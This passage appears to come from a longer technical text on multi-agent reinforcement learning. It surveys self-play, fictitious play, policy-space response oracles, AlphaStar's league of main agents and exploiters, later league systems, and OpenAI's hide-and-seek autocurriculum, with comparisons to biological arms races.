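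Berner and colleagues later trained a second network, Rerun, from scratch in the final version of the game. After two months and about a fifth of the computation used to train OpenAI Five, Rerun won over 98 percent of its games against the final OpenAI Five, so the network that beat the world champions was far from the best possible. OpenAI Five's success doesn't establish how much training against past opponents contributed, since the researchers chose many details of the system without fully comparing alternatives. They describe their method as similar in spirit to fictitious play, but fictitious play's guarantee concerns the average of all past play, while OpenAI Five competed with its latest network.

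### Policy-space response oracles

OpenAI Five's rule scores past versions by their results against the current network. A more systematic approach also considers how they do against one another. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced policy-space response oracles, which treat whole policies as the moves of a small game:

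1. Play the existing policies against one another and record the average scores in a payoff matrix.
2. Solve that matrix for a mixture of policies, such as its Nash equilibrium.
3. Use reinforcement learning to train a new policy as a best response, drawing an opponent from the mixture for each game.
4. Add the new policy to the collection and return to the first step.

The choice of mixture in the second step determines which method results:

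| weights on the existing policies | method |
|---|---|
| all on the latest | self-play |
| equal | fictitious play |
| equilibrium of the payoff matrix | double oracle |

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the collection starts with only rock. The equilibrium is rock and the best response is paper. Once paper is added, the equilibrium is to play only paper, so the next policy is scissors. With all three, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no response can beat it, so the process stops. Self-play would have gone from scissors back to rock.

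The double oracle method always reaches an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. Any best response that beats the current equilibrium mixture must be new, and new strategies eventually run out. In the worst case, as in rock-paper-scissors, the collection has to include every strategy in the game. Neural networks add uncertainty because training may fail to find an improvement that exists.

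The method also takes a lot of computation. The hundredth policy has to play all 99 others to fill in the matrix, and it may have to relearn basic skills that earlier policies already had. Lanctot and colleagues offer a version that reduces the computation by training a fixed number of policies in parallel, each against slightly outdated copies of the others.

Equilibrium mixtures can also leave gaps in training. In the example, scissors trained only against paper, because rock had no weight in the equilibrium at that point. A large network could learn nothing about situations that equilibrium play never reaches. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every policy in the collection a minimum probability of being chosen.

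### Training only on opponents that an agent beats

Training against the collection's equilibrium mixture stops producing new policies once that mixture is also an equilibrium of the whole game. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this with the disc game, where any three agents arranged in a triangle around the center have such a mixture. If the triangle's corners are half a unit from the center, each agent beats the next by 0.22. If they are one unit away, the margin is 0.87. The two trios tie when both play their equilibrium mixtures, but the trio with the larger triangle wins by more against an opponent who always plays the same way.

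Their alternative, the rectified Nash response, keeps enlarging the triangle. It takes each agent v that the current equilibrium uses and trains it only against the agents that it beats or ties, weighted by their equilibrium probabilities pᵢ. In symbols, the agent's objective is the sum over opponents wᵢ of

pᵢ × max(φ(v, wᵢ), 0)

where φ(v, wᵢ) is its score. The maximum replaces every loss with zero, so an agent has no reason to work on its weaknesses.

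The disc shows why this can help, even though it seems backwards. Rock trained only against scissors moves outward and becomes a more decisive rock, whereas rock trained against paper moves inward and becomes more like scissors. If all three agents trained against the opponents that beat them, the triangle would shrink and they would become more alike. When one agent beats all others, the equilibrium uses only that agent, and the method reduces to a form of self-play.

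Balduzzi and colleagues tested the method on two games with large cyclic parts. In Colonel Blotto, each agent divides ten coins among three areas. Differentiable Lotto replaces the coins with a continuous choice so that training can use gradients. In this game, each agent places several servers on a plane and divides one unit of resources among them. Nine customers at random points favor the servers nearest to them, and an agent scores well if customers favor the servers that hold most of its resources.

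In the experiments, every method had the same training budget, and each resulting population then played its best mixture against those of the others. The rectified response did best in both games across a wide range of budgets. Responding to the equilibrium did about as well as responding to all past agents with equal weight, and self-play did worst.

The comparison put self-play at a disadvantage because it counted only the final agent. When the researchers kept all the agents self-play had produced, the gap in Differentiable Lotto narrowed, and in Colonel Blotto self-play slightly outperformed both unrectified methods. Hernandez and colleagues found something similar in repeated rock-paper-scissors, where the past versions of an agent that cycled formed a useful collection.

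The rectified method may fill the population with narrow specialists if every agent can find some trick that works against only one or two others. The method also has no close counterpart in ordinary selection, where losses to enemies reduce an organism's fitness as much as successes raise it.

### Bringing back extinct types

Natural selection also does not preserve old types the way training with saved opponents does. Under the replicator equation, a lost type never returns. After the toxin-producing and sensitive bacteria disappeared from Benjamin Kerr's shaken flasks, the remaining resistant cells no longer competed with them. Mutation or migration can sometimes restore a lost type, and dormant eggs, such as those of the water flea, can carry old types forward for decades.

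A training system can store an exact copy of every policy and bring any of them back. In OpenAI Five's pool, a past version's probability could become very small but never reached zero. Lanctot and colleagues modified the replicator equation by raising, after each step, any share that had fallen below a fixed minimum. The biological equivalent would be steady immigration from a place where every type survives.

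As a result, an agent can lose reward for forgetting how to beat a strategy that no current agent uses. In rock-paper-scissors, scissors does best against a population made up entirely of paper, however common rock used to be. If the learner also plays saved copies of rock, it loses those games when it switches to scissors. With equal weights on all past versions, adding the thousandth changes the mixture of opponents by only 0.1 percent, so the learner's objective changes much more slowly than in plain self-play.

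Unlike a revived population of water fleas, which could evolve again, a frozen policy repeats the same strategy, including its mistakes, however often the learner exploits them. A saved policy can also become outdated when the game changes. OpenAI had to convert its entire collection of saved policies at each surgery, and any that the conversion damaged would have remained weaker opponents for the rest of training.

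## AlphaStar's league of main agents and exploiters

OpenAI Five practiced against past versions of a single agent, so its pool contained only strategies the agent had once used. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing StarCraft II, also trained separate agents to look for weaknesses. The agents trained against a growing collection of their frozen past versions, which DeepMind called the league.

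### Why plain self-play struggles in StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a real-time war game in which two players gather resources, build bases and train armies. A player who loses every building loses the game. Each player chooses one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings. Players see only what their own units see, so they must scout to learn what the opponent is building. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that a game takes about ten minutes and thousands of actions, with roughly 10^26 possible choices at each step. The reward for the match itself comes only at the end and is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

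Units can counter one another in a loop, much as rock, paper and scissors do. DeepMind's October 2019 post *AlphaStar* gives the example of three Protoss units, the Void Ray, the Stalker and the Immortal. An agent that trains only against its own latest version can go around such a loop indefinitely, like the agent in the disc game.

New strategies are also hard to discover. An agent that has learned to fight well with ground units loses more games if it starts building aircraft and flies them badly, even if skilled use of aircraft would win. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps needed to use them well. DeepMind describes a vicious circle in which an agent abandons strategies that take longer to perfect, which then look even weaker because the agent no longer practices them.

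DeepMind found that fictitious self-play, which trains an agent against all its past policies equally, did not produce strong agents either. The agent learns little from many of its games because it already beats those opponents almost every time.

### Choosing opponents by win rate

AlphaStar's alternative is prioritized fictitious self-play, which picks frozen opponents according to how well the learner currently does against them. If the learner beats opponent B with probability x_B, it plays B with probability

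P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ_C f(x_C)

where the sum covers all the candidate opponents C. The function f sets the priorities. The default is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favors opponents that the learner seldom beats, and more strongly so for larger p. With p = 0 every opponent is equally likely, as in fictitious self-play. DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, an open-source implementation of the league, uses p = 2. The alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), favors opponents of about the learner's own strength.

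Suppose there are three opponents, which the learner beats 90, 50 and 20 percent of the time:

| learner's win rate | (1 − x)² | share of games | x(1 − x) | share of games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **90%** | 0.01 | 1% | 0.09 | 18% |
| **50%** | 0.25 | 28% | 0.25 | 50% |
| **20%** | 0.64 | 71% | 0.16 | 32% |

The second weighting is the factor that determines how much an agent gains from a small improvement in a game that follows Elo ratings. It therefore suits a learner that loses nearly all its games against the hardest opponents and learns almost nothing from them. Vinyals and colleagues used it for struggling main agents and for exploiters that had just started training.

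Like frequency-dependent selection, prioritized sampling makes an opponent common when it does well against the learner and rare when it does badly. A type that has almost vanished returns only slowly under the replicator equation, but prioritized sampling recalculates every share from the current win rates. If the learner loses its ability to beat a player from the first week, that player becomes a frequent opponent again as soon as the estimated win rate drops. Separate machines played extra evaluation games to keep these estimates up to date.

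### Why this approximates a worst-case objective

Fictitious self-play maximizes the learner's average win rate over past opponents. Vinyals and colleagues describe the weighting (1 − x)^p as a smooth approximation of maximizing the lowest win rate instead. A short calculation shows why. Suppose that the list of opponents stays fixed. Each training step raises the win rates x_B, giving each one a weight proportional to (1 − x_B)^p. The slope of (1 − x)^(p+1) is −(p + 1)(1 − x)^p, so the step goes in the direction that most quickly lowers

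L = Σ_B (1 − x_B)^(p+1)

With p = 0, L is the sum of the learner's rates of failing to win, so lowering L raises the average win rate. As p grows, the largest of these rates dominates the sum. In the example, the rates are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, and the hardest opponent accounts for 57 percent of L when p is 0, 80 percent when p is 2 and over 99 percent when p is 10.

A change of strategy can improve one objective while worsening the other. For example, a change might gain 10 percentage points against the hardest opponent and lose 6 against each of the other two. It lowers the average win rate by 0.7 points, so an agent trained by fictitious self-play would not adopt it. With p = 2, the weighted gain is 0.71 × 10 − 0.28 × 6 − 0.01 × 6, or about 5.4 points, so the agent would adopt it.

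This matters most when few players in the league exploit a weakness. Suppose the learner beats 899 players 90 percent of the time and one exploiter 10 percent of the time. Uniform sampling gives that exploiter 0.1 percent of the games, so the learner's losses to it have little effect on its training. With p = 2, the exploiter gets about 8 percent.

As long as the league is fixed, prioritized sampling therefore trains an agent on a fixed objective, L. Each new player adds a term to L without removing the old ones, whereas in plain self-play a new opponent replaces the old one. But a main agent uses prioritized sampling for only some of its games, so L is only part of its objective.

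### The three kinds of agent

Twelve agents learned at the same time: for each race, one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters.

The main agents are the ones DeepMind entered in games against people. They play 35 percent of their training games in self-play, against the current main agents of all three races. Another 50 percent are against past players from the whole league, chosen by prioritized sampling. The last 15 percent are against past main agents that they can no longer beat and past main exploiters. If none of these opponents is difficult for them, they use these games for self-play too.

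A main exploiter trains only to beat the main agents. It starts as a network that imitates human players, so at first it has little chance against a main agent that has trained for weeks. Half of the time, and if its chance of winning is below 20 percent, it plays past versions of the main agents, with the weighting x(1 − x). Otherwise it plays the current ones.

League exploiters play past members of the whole league under prioritized sampling. They search for strategies that no player in the league can beat, including ones that would be easy to counter once seen. Main exploiters do not train against league exploiters, so a league exploiter can use a fragile strategy without facing an opponent that specializes in punishing it.

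The agents also differ in when they add a frozen copy of themselves to the league and in what they do next:

| | adds a frozen copy | then resets to the human-imitating network |
|---|---|---|
| **main agent** | every 2 billion steps | never |
| **main exploiter** | on beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | always |
| **league exploiter** | on beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | with a probability of 25% |

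Each agent processed about 50,000 steps a second, so 2 billion steps took about 11 hours. A main exploiter therefore had less than a day to progress from imitating people to beating the current main agents. The resets encourage variety, since an exploiter that starts again may find a different weakness.

DeepMind compares exploiters to friends who help a player practice by exposing flaws, without trying to become strong against everyone themselves. A main agent trains only against current main agents and frozen players, so a weakness that an exploiter finds does not affect its training until a frozen copy of that exploiter joins the league. In nature, by contrast, a parasite that can infect a common host harms it immediately. Each StarCraft match is zero-sum, but the league as a whole is not, because each learner counts results against a different mixture of opponents.

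### How human games kept strategies in use

Exploiters can only exploit a weakness if they can play the strategy that reveals it. DeepMind gave all the agents a stock of strategies by first training them to imitate people. It trained them on 971,000 recorded games by players in roughly the top 22 percent, then refined them on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. These agents were already better than 84 percent of ranked human players.

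Reinforcement learning could still have erased most of what the agents had learned by imitation. To prevent this, Vinyals and colleagues penalized every agent throughout training when its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitating network. They also gave the main agents extra rewards for following particular human strategies. The system took a strategy from the human data and summarized it as the first 20 units and buildings and the totals produced during the game. The main agent received this summary as an input and earned more reward for matching it more closely. Each of the extra rewards was active a quarter of the time, and in some games the agent received no summary and chose its own strategy.

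AlphaStar's extra rewards could keep a strategy with a below-average payoff in use until the agent had learned to play it well. They also trained the agent to resemble human play as well as to win, and this part of the objective did not change as the opponents changed.

In a small-scale experiment, the ratings of the main agents rose as Vinyals and colleagues added each use of human data:

| training | Elo rating |
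|---|---|
| **no human data** | 149 |
| **imitation only** | 936 |
| **reinforcement learning from the imitating network** | 1,020 |
| **with the penalty for moving away from it** | 1,400 |
| **with the human strategy summaries as well** | 1,540 |

On this scale, a program that does nothing scores zero, and the game's built-in "very easy" and "elite" opponents score 418 and 603. Without human data, the agent was therefore weaker than the easiest built-in opponent. Training the imitating network further without the penalty gained only 84 points over imitation alone, and adding the penalty gained another 380.

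### From imitation to Grandmaster

The full run lasted 44 days and had 12 learners, each using 32 of Google's specialized AI chips and running 16,000 games at once. Together, the learners added almost 900 frozen players to the league.

DeepMind then had the three main agents play on Battle.net, the game's official online service, under anonymous accounts. It limited them to 22 actions in any five seconds and made them move a camera around the map as human players do. The final versions reached ratings of 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. All three were in Grandmaster, the highest league, and rated above 99.8 percent of ranked players. They won 25, 18 and 18 of their last 30 games respectively.

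These games tested AlphaStar against players who did not know whom they were facing. According to Scientific American, after 50 games at the midpoint of training, some players noticed that three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, and DeepMind stopped that round of testing. Vinyals and colleagues note that blind matches do not directly measure how well people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

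### What the exploiters and the sampling rule contributed

To find out which parts of the league mattered, Vinyals and colleagues ran smaller leagues on one map, with Protoss against Protoss. Each run lasted 10 billion steps, about a twentieth of what a learner processed in the full run. The first comparison added the exploiters one kind at a time:

| league | Elo rating of the main agents | performance of the whole league |
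|---|---|---|
| **main agents only** | 1,540 | 6% |
| **with main exploiters** | 1,693 | 35% |
| **with league exploiters as well** | 1,824 | 62% |

The last column gives the expected result when whole leagues compete and each plays its Nash equilibrium mixture of players. This result improves partly because exploiters are useful members of the mixture. Exploiters also raised the main agents' ratings by a total of 284 points. A lead of that size corresponds to winning 67 or 76 percent of games, depending on which of the paper's two formulas is used to convert ratings into win probabilities.

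The rating test may have somewhat favored the larger leagues because its opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full run. Only a league with exploiters would have prepared the main agents for similar opponents.

The second comparison used only main agents and varied how they chose opponents. As a measure of forgetting, it recorded an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over the run:

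| opponents | Elo rating | lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| **all past players equally** | 1,143 | 69% |
| **past players by prioritized sampling** | 1,273 | 70% |
| **current version only** | 1,519 | 46% |
| **half current version, half prioritized** | 1,540 | 71% |

Training only against past players avoided the forgetting seen in self-play, but agents learned more slowly. Combining the two methods gave fast learning without the forgetting. The combination rated only 21 points higher than self-play alone, so self-play did not fail over this short run. Forgetting could do more harm in a run twenty times as long, but Vinyals and colleagues report no run of that length with self-play alone.

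Prioritized sampling led to about as much forgetting as equal sampling, but it gave a 130-point rating advantage. This fits its original purpose, which was to avoid wasting games on opponents the learner already beats.

### Whether the league went in cycles

Vinyals and colleagues looked for cycling by computing the Nash equilibrium of all the frozen players at successive points in the run. Most of the weight was on recent players, whereas old players should have kept a large share if the main agents had been returning to old strategies. Player 40, for example, entered the equilibrium when it joined the league on day 20 and had dropped out by day 25, because newer players dominated it.

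"Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning" also counts three-way loops, in which each player beat the next at least 70 percent of the time. About 3 million loops included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. Main agents made up a quarter of the learners. If they also made up a quarter of the players, about one trio in 64 would consist only of main agents, and nearly 50,000 of those trios would have formed loops if loops were equally common among all trios. The main agents were therefore far more transitive than the rest of the league. StarCraft II still had many cycles, which the exploiters kept finding.

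This is good evidence that the main agents did not repeatedly forget and relearn the strategies in their own league. It doesn't rule out weaknesses that no league member exploited. As a partial check, Vinyals and colleagues trained 17 further agents, without exploiters, to follow particular human strategies such as early flying units. The main agents beat a growing share of these agents as training went on.

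The main exploiters also became less successful over time, which Vinyals and colleagues took as another sign that the main agents had grown more robust. But the exploiters were repeatedly reset to a policy trained to imitate human play, so their success would also have fallen if they could no longer catch up and the main agents' remaining weaknesses went unnoticed.

### Weaknesses that the league missed

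An earlier version of AlphaStar had a strong record but also a simple weakness. DeepMind's January 2019 post *AlphaStar* reports 5–0 victories over two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. The league for that version ran for 14 days, and DeepMind took the agents for the matches from its Nash equilibrium. Irpan's *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2* points out that each professional faced a different agent in every game, and so had no chance to study one opponent.

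MaNa then won a live exhibition game against a prototype that had to control a camera and had trained for only seven days. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* attributes the win to a blatant failure in how AlphaStar managed its units. MaNa kept landing small groups of soldiers from transports, and AlphaStar wasted time marching its army back and forth across the map.

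*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points to games in DeepMind's published recordings in which Grandmaster players easily beat the Grandmaster version of AlphaStar with uncommon strategies. One was the cannon rush, in which a Protoss player builds defensive cannons near the enemy base at the start of the game. AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively, so it often did not detect the opponent's strategy in advance.

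Cannon rushes had been popular in the January league until the agents moved on from them, and one of the 17 strategies used to test the final version was a cannon rush. But the opponents in that test were AI agents, and doing well against their cannon rushes evidently did not protect AlphaStar from the way people played the strategy.

Huang, Wu and colleagues also rebuilt AlphaStar's training with less computation and ran it for ten days. The exploiters gradually stopped finding weaknesses in the main agent, which supports the less favorable explanation for the decline that Vinyals and colleagues had seen. However, the reduced computation may have caused the exploiters to fall behind sooner.

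### Leagues with stronger exploiters

Leagues with less compute had run into this problem before. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) copied AlphaStar's setup for Zerg against Zerg but generated games at only 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed. In several repetitions, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks. Giving the exploiters as many steps as AlphaStar's would have taken more than ten days per attempt, and with fewer steps they couldn't catch up with a main agent that never restarted.

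To fix this, they gave exploiters a better starting point. "Specific exploiters" began from networks trained on human games that featured a particular unit or strategy, such as attacking with workers. "Evolutionary exploiters" inherited the weights of whichever past exploiter did best against the main agent. These opponents were strong, but many were similar, and the main agent's estimates of its chances changed abruptly when several joined the league in quick succession. An "adaptive" version therefore inherited weights from a past exploiter that won between 20 and 50 percent of its games against the main agent.

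Because these exploiters use inheritance, they are closer to biological evolution than AlphaStar's exploiters, which mostly restarted from the same ancestor. TStarBot-X trained for 57 days, also using hand-written rules about which units counter which, and then beat two Grandmaster players 7–0 and 4–1. Unlike AlphaStar's final version, it did not have to move a camera.

Huang, Wu and colleagues' system, ROA-Star, keeps AlphaStar-style exploiters and adds two groups of agents. Each agent in these groups practices one human strategy until its next reset. The first group starts from the main agent's latest weights and refines a strategy that the main agent already plays well, to find the main agent's mistakes in individual fights. The second starts from a model trained to imitate humans and learns a strategy that the main agent executes badly. AlphaStar's reward for resembling a strategy let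 agents collect points for common units while skipping the crucial ones. Agents in the second group therefore earn these points only until they first depart from the strategy.

ROA-Star also encourages scouting. An additional network predicts the opponent's hidden units and buildings from what is visible, and the agent earns a reward when new information makes the prediction more accurate. In a five-day comparison, adding this network and reward to AlphaStar's training raised the win rate against one Stalker-based strategy from 22 to 52 percent. The gains against three other strategies were 6 to 10 percentage points.

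After ten days, Huang, Wu and colleagues tested the main agents of ROA-Star and the AlphaStar replica against every player from both leagues:

| | AlphaStar replica | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| **average win rate** | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| **win rate against its hardest opponent** | 1% | 44% |

The replica thus had a respectable average even though one opponent beat it almost every time. However, the comparison favors ROA-Star, which had trained against its own league's strong exploiters, while the replica first faced them in the test.

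ROA-Star also played 20 games against each of three professionals, who could study it as they played. It beat one 12–8 and drew 10–10 with the other two. Huang, Wu and colleagues conclude that nobody found a strategy that consistently beat it. But it led early in every series and its win rate fell as the professionals experimented, so it must have lost most of the later games in the two drawn series.

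### Leagues since 2025

Recent systems often keep only part of AlphaStar's design. *Strategy Masking* (2025) trains agents for the bluffing card game Coup in a league without league exploiters. After every 50,000 games, it freezes a copy of the main learner and trains a new exploiter from random weights for another 50,000. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses prioritized sampling, as DeepMind did, to avoid games against opponents that are far too weak or too strong.

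Other leagues get variety from opponents that are not past versions of the learner. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner races its past versions 75 percent of the time and 20 fixed policies the rest of the time. Four of those policies had trained only for fast laps and ignored other racers. The poker system in *AlphaExploitem* (2026) keeps a league of fixed size, in which a new agent replaces the lowest-rated member if it has a higher Elo rating. This rule could discard a specialist that beats the learner but loses to everyone else, and AlphaStar's exploiters were often specialists of this kind. The system also trains against past versions and against hand-made opponents with deliberate flaws, such as betting too aggressively.

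Two studies from 2026 tested this kind of training by attacking the finished agents. *Learning to Contest* studies groups that share a resource that a selfish agent tries to take for itself. An unprotected group scores 6 on its exploitability scale. Groups trained against one fixed selfish agent scored between 1.90 and 2.24, and groups trained against a growing pool of learned exploiters scored between 1.20 and 1.51.

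*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) froze the highest-rated agent from each of several two-player training methods and trained a new exploiter against it for as long as the exploiter kept improving. League training and policy-space response oracles produced more robust agents than training without an opponent. But every agent eventually lost more than half of its games to its exploiter, so none was close to a Nash equilibrium.

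## Hide-and-seek and tasks that agents set for one another

AlphaStar's exploiters were trained to find new problems for the main agents, and DeepMind decided when the exploiters restarted and whom they played. Ordinary learners can create new problems for each other without this arrangement, because each one's improvement changes the skills the other needs. In 2019, OpenAI had two teams of agents play hide-and-seek hundreds of millions of times among movable boxes and ramps. The teams went through six strategies, and the researchers had not expected the last two.

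### What an autocurriculum is

The term "autocurriculum" comes from Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*. They first describe a single player who places black stones on a 19×19 board to surround as much territory as possible. The player soon finds that the best plan is to line the edge of the board, and then has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player who places white stones turns the game into Go, which people have studied for thousands of years.

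They define a challenge as a change in how well a policy does compared with the alternatives. Suppose two strategies both earn 1 while the opponent plays A, so a learner has no reason to prefer either. If the opponent switches to B and the strategies now earn 0 and 2, the learner has a reason to prefer the second, although the payoff matrix hasn't changed. Once the learner switches to that strategy, the opponent's best response may change too. An autocurriculum is a sequence of such challenges that the learners generate themselves.

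An agent must choose a strategy and also learn to carry it out through a long series of small actions. It is very unlikely to discover a complicated behavior by chance. Leibo and colleagues argue that a changing opponent helps through "exploration by exploitation". The learner only tries to increase its reward, but as its old habits stop working, it ends up in situations it would not otherwise have visited.

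Leibo and colleagues call a challenge exogenous if it comes from a rival, and endogenous if it comes from conflict within a group. Herders who share a pasture face an endogenous challenge. Each gains by grazing more animals, and one herder's restraint would not save the grass. The group can solve this by punishing overgrazing, but punishment takes effort that each herder would rather leave to the others. This creates another dilemma, which may require a further rule.

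Neither kind of challenge guarantees anything new. In rock-paper-scissors, the same challenges keep returning, and Leibo and colleagues describe the result as an autocurriculum that "endlessly chases its own tail". Forgetting old strategies can cause the same repetition in other games, though some forgetting is harmless. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, often played certain chess openings midway through training and later dropped them, presumably because it had found better ones.

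### The rules of the hide-and-seek game

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) placed teams of up to three hiders and up to three seekers in a simulated physical world. Each game had two ramps, three to nine boxes, and walls in random positions. Agents could move, drag objects, and lock them in place. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

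Each game lasted 240 time steps. For the first 40 percent, the seekers could not move and nobody received a reward, which gave the hiders time to run away or rearrange the objects. At every later step, each hider received +1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. Each seeker received the opposite reward. If the seekers saw someone during 36 of the 144 scored steps, each hider would finish with 108 − 36 = 72 points and each seeker with −72. Agents also received a penalty for straying too far outside the play area, but no reward for touching an object.

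The agents learned by self-play, using the same reinforcement learning algorithm as OpenAI Five. One network controlled both teams, although each agent acted on its own observations and memory. When Baker and colleagues gave each agent its own network instead, the same six phases appeared but took more games.

### Six phases under one reward

| phase | who changed | new behavior | approximate number of games |
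|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | both teams | seekers chase and hiders run | from the start |
| **2** | hiders | build shelters from boxes and lock them | 25 million |
| **3** | seekers | use ramps to get over the walls | 100 million |
| **4** | hiders | lock the ramps out of reach | 110 million |
| **5** | seekers | ride on top of boxes | 380 million |
| **6** | hiders | lock every box before building | later |

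A shelter made chasing almost useless, because the seekers could not see through the boxes or unlock them. The seekers needed another 75 million games to learn to push a ramp against the shelter and jump in. The hiders countered this only 10 million games later by dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area before the seekers could move. The hiders had already learned to move and lock boxes, which may be why they developed this defense so quickly.

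Baker and colleagues thought this would be the last new strategy. But after about 380 million games, the seekers began bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing the ramp to get on top of the box, and "surfing" it to the shelter. The simulator allowed this because an agent could move itself even when it was not on the ground, and a box it was holding moved with it. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes first.

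The reward rule was the same in the first game as in the last. In the notation of the Background section, J(θ, φ) was a fixed function of both teams' parameters, but each team faced opponents whose parameters kept changing. Carrying a ramp was pointless for the seekers when the hiders ran around in the open, valuable once the hiders built shelters, and impossible once the hiders locked the ramps. Until the seekers learned to use ramps, hiding them would only have wasted the hiders' preparation time. The value of each skill depended on what the other team did, much as fitness under frequency-dependent selection depends on how common each type is in the population.

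The reward was therefore a poor guide to what the agents had learned. Baker and colleagues note in a footnote that a new skill does not necessarily raise a team's reward, and that the hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered shelters. OpenAI adds in its post on the experiment that reward cannot show whether two teams are improving equally or have both stopped improving.

### How much depended on scale and variety

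The default network took 132.3 million games, or about 34 hours, to reach phase 4. (The table's figure of 110 million comes from the paper's description of the phases, so the counts are only approximate.) Batch size, the amount of experience used in each network update, made a large difference. With batches of 8,000 or 16,000 short segments of play, the agents never reached phase 4 within the games allotted. Above 32,000, larger batches mainly saved time and hardly changed the number of games needed.

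Fewer phases appeared when Baker and colleagues made features such as the walls and starting positions less random. Sometimes the hiders settled for a simpler strategy, such as running away while holding a box as a shield. A shield may be good enough in a familiar room, but building a shelter that works in many different rooms takes a more general skill. The agents also needed much more training when locks belonged to individual agents rather than teams.

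The six phases therefore depended on the design of the game as well as on competition. The designers had supplied objects that could serve as tools, locks that opponents could not undo, and a head start for the hiders. Baker and colleagues expect no further phases in this version of the game.

### Whether the skills carried over

For comparison, OpenAI trained agents with intrinsic motivation, which rewards exploration instead of success at a game. The agents earned more reward for reaching situations they had been in less often. When a situation was defined only by the positions of the boxes, the agents learned to move boxes. When it was defined by everything that the hide-and-seek agents could observe, the agents trained with intrinsic motivation interacted with the boxes less and did not build anything recognizable.

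Baker and colleagues then took both kinds of agent, along with an untrained network, and trained them on five new tasks:

| task | result of training on hide-and-seek first |
|---|---|
| **count objects that have moved out of sight** | slightly worse than intrinsic motivation |
| **lock a box and return to the start** | slightly better than both alternatives |
| **lock several boxes in the right order** | slightly better than both alternatives |
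| **move boxes to marked places** | slightly better than both alternatives |
| **build a shelter around an object** | no better in the end than intrinsic motivation, and slower to learn |

The last result is surprising, since the hiders had practiced building shelters more than anything else. OpenAI acknowledges that the gains were not drastic and that the agents could not use their building skill in other contexts without much more training. Baker and colleagues suspect that each skill was tied to the situation in which the agents had learned it. Hiders may have learned to use boxes to protect themselves from seekers without learning a general concept of enclosure. Although the six phases are good evidence that competition can produce complicated behavior, they are only weak evidence that it produces abilities useful outside the game.

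### A ladder or part of a cycle

Each new strategy in the table answers the one before, which makes the sequence look like a ladder. A cycle would look the same for its first few steps. Suppose that hiders either just build a shelter or also lock the ramps, that seekers either chase or bring ramps, and that the hiders stay hidden for these shares of the time:

| | seekers chase | seekers bring ramps |
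|---|---|---|
| **shelter only** | 90% | 30% |
| **shelter and locked ramps** | 80% | 85% |

The invented numbers reflect the assumptions that locking the ramps leaves hiders less time for building and that seekers waste time on ramps they can't move. When the hiders build shelters and the seekers chase, the seekers do better by switching to ramps, and the hiders then do better by locking them. These steps match phases 2 to 4. But the seekers' best response to locked ramps is to go back to chasing. The hiders then do better by leaving the ramps unlocked, which makes ramps useful to the seekers again. If locking the ramps took no time away from building, the hiders would have no reason to stop, and the sequence would end with the ramps locked and the seekers chasing.

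One could distinguish the two cases by saving both teams at every phase and having all the saved seekers play all the saved hiders, as in the tournaments described earlier. On a ladder, the final hiders would still be hard to find for every earlier team of seekers, including the ramp users of phase 3. In a cycle, some old team of seekers would do better against them than more recent seekers do. The saved teams should also play in unfamiliar rooms, since a tournament in the training rooms could miss a weakness that only appears elsewhere. A longer training run would be a second test, because in a cycle the hiders would eventually stop locking the ramps.

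The order in which the strategies appeared cannot settle the matter. The paper's appendix shows that the agents gained an ability to count objects during phase 1 and later lost it, so later agents did not simply add new abilities to those of earlier ones. This is not a strategy cycle, because nothing indicates that losing the ability made the agents easier to beat.

*Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025) describes a system that appears to cycle. An attacker learns to send units against a team of defenders, which learns to survive for as long as possible. When the attacker attacks from the side, the defenders spread out. The attacker then switches to a tandem formation, and the defenders respond by concentrating their fire. Survival times rose and fell repeatedly, and when one side stopped learning, the other soon stopped making progress. The paper presents the cycle as a useful way to avoid settling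 on one brittle policy. However, the survival times show only that the advantage shifted back and forth, which would also happen if both sides were steadily getting stronger.

### Arms races in nature

In *Arms races between and within species*, Dawkins and Krebs (1979) describe how an adaptation in one lineage, such as a predator, can change the selection pressure on another, such as its prey, whose counter-adaptation then changes the pressure on the first. If this continues, it can become a runaway escalation. In a symmetric arms race, such as one between males competing for mates, both sides are trying to do the same thing. Hide-and-seek is asymmetric, like the contest between cuckoos and their hosts, the birds whose nests they lay eggs in. Hosts are good at detecting cuckoo eggs but bad at detecting cuckoo nestlings, which Dawkins and Krebs think arms races may help to explain.

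One side may have an advantage because selection acts on it more strongly. Dawkins and Krebs call this the life-dinner principle, because a rabbit that loses a chase dies, while a fox that loses one only misses a meal. The reward in hide-and-seek has no such imbalance, since the game is zero-sum.

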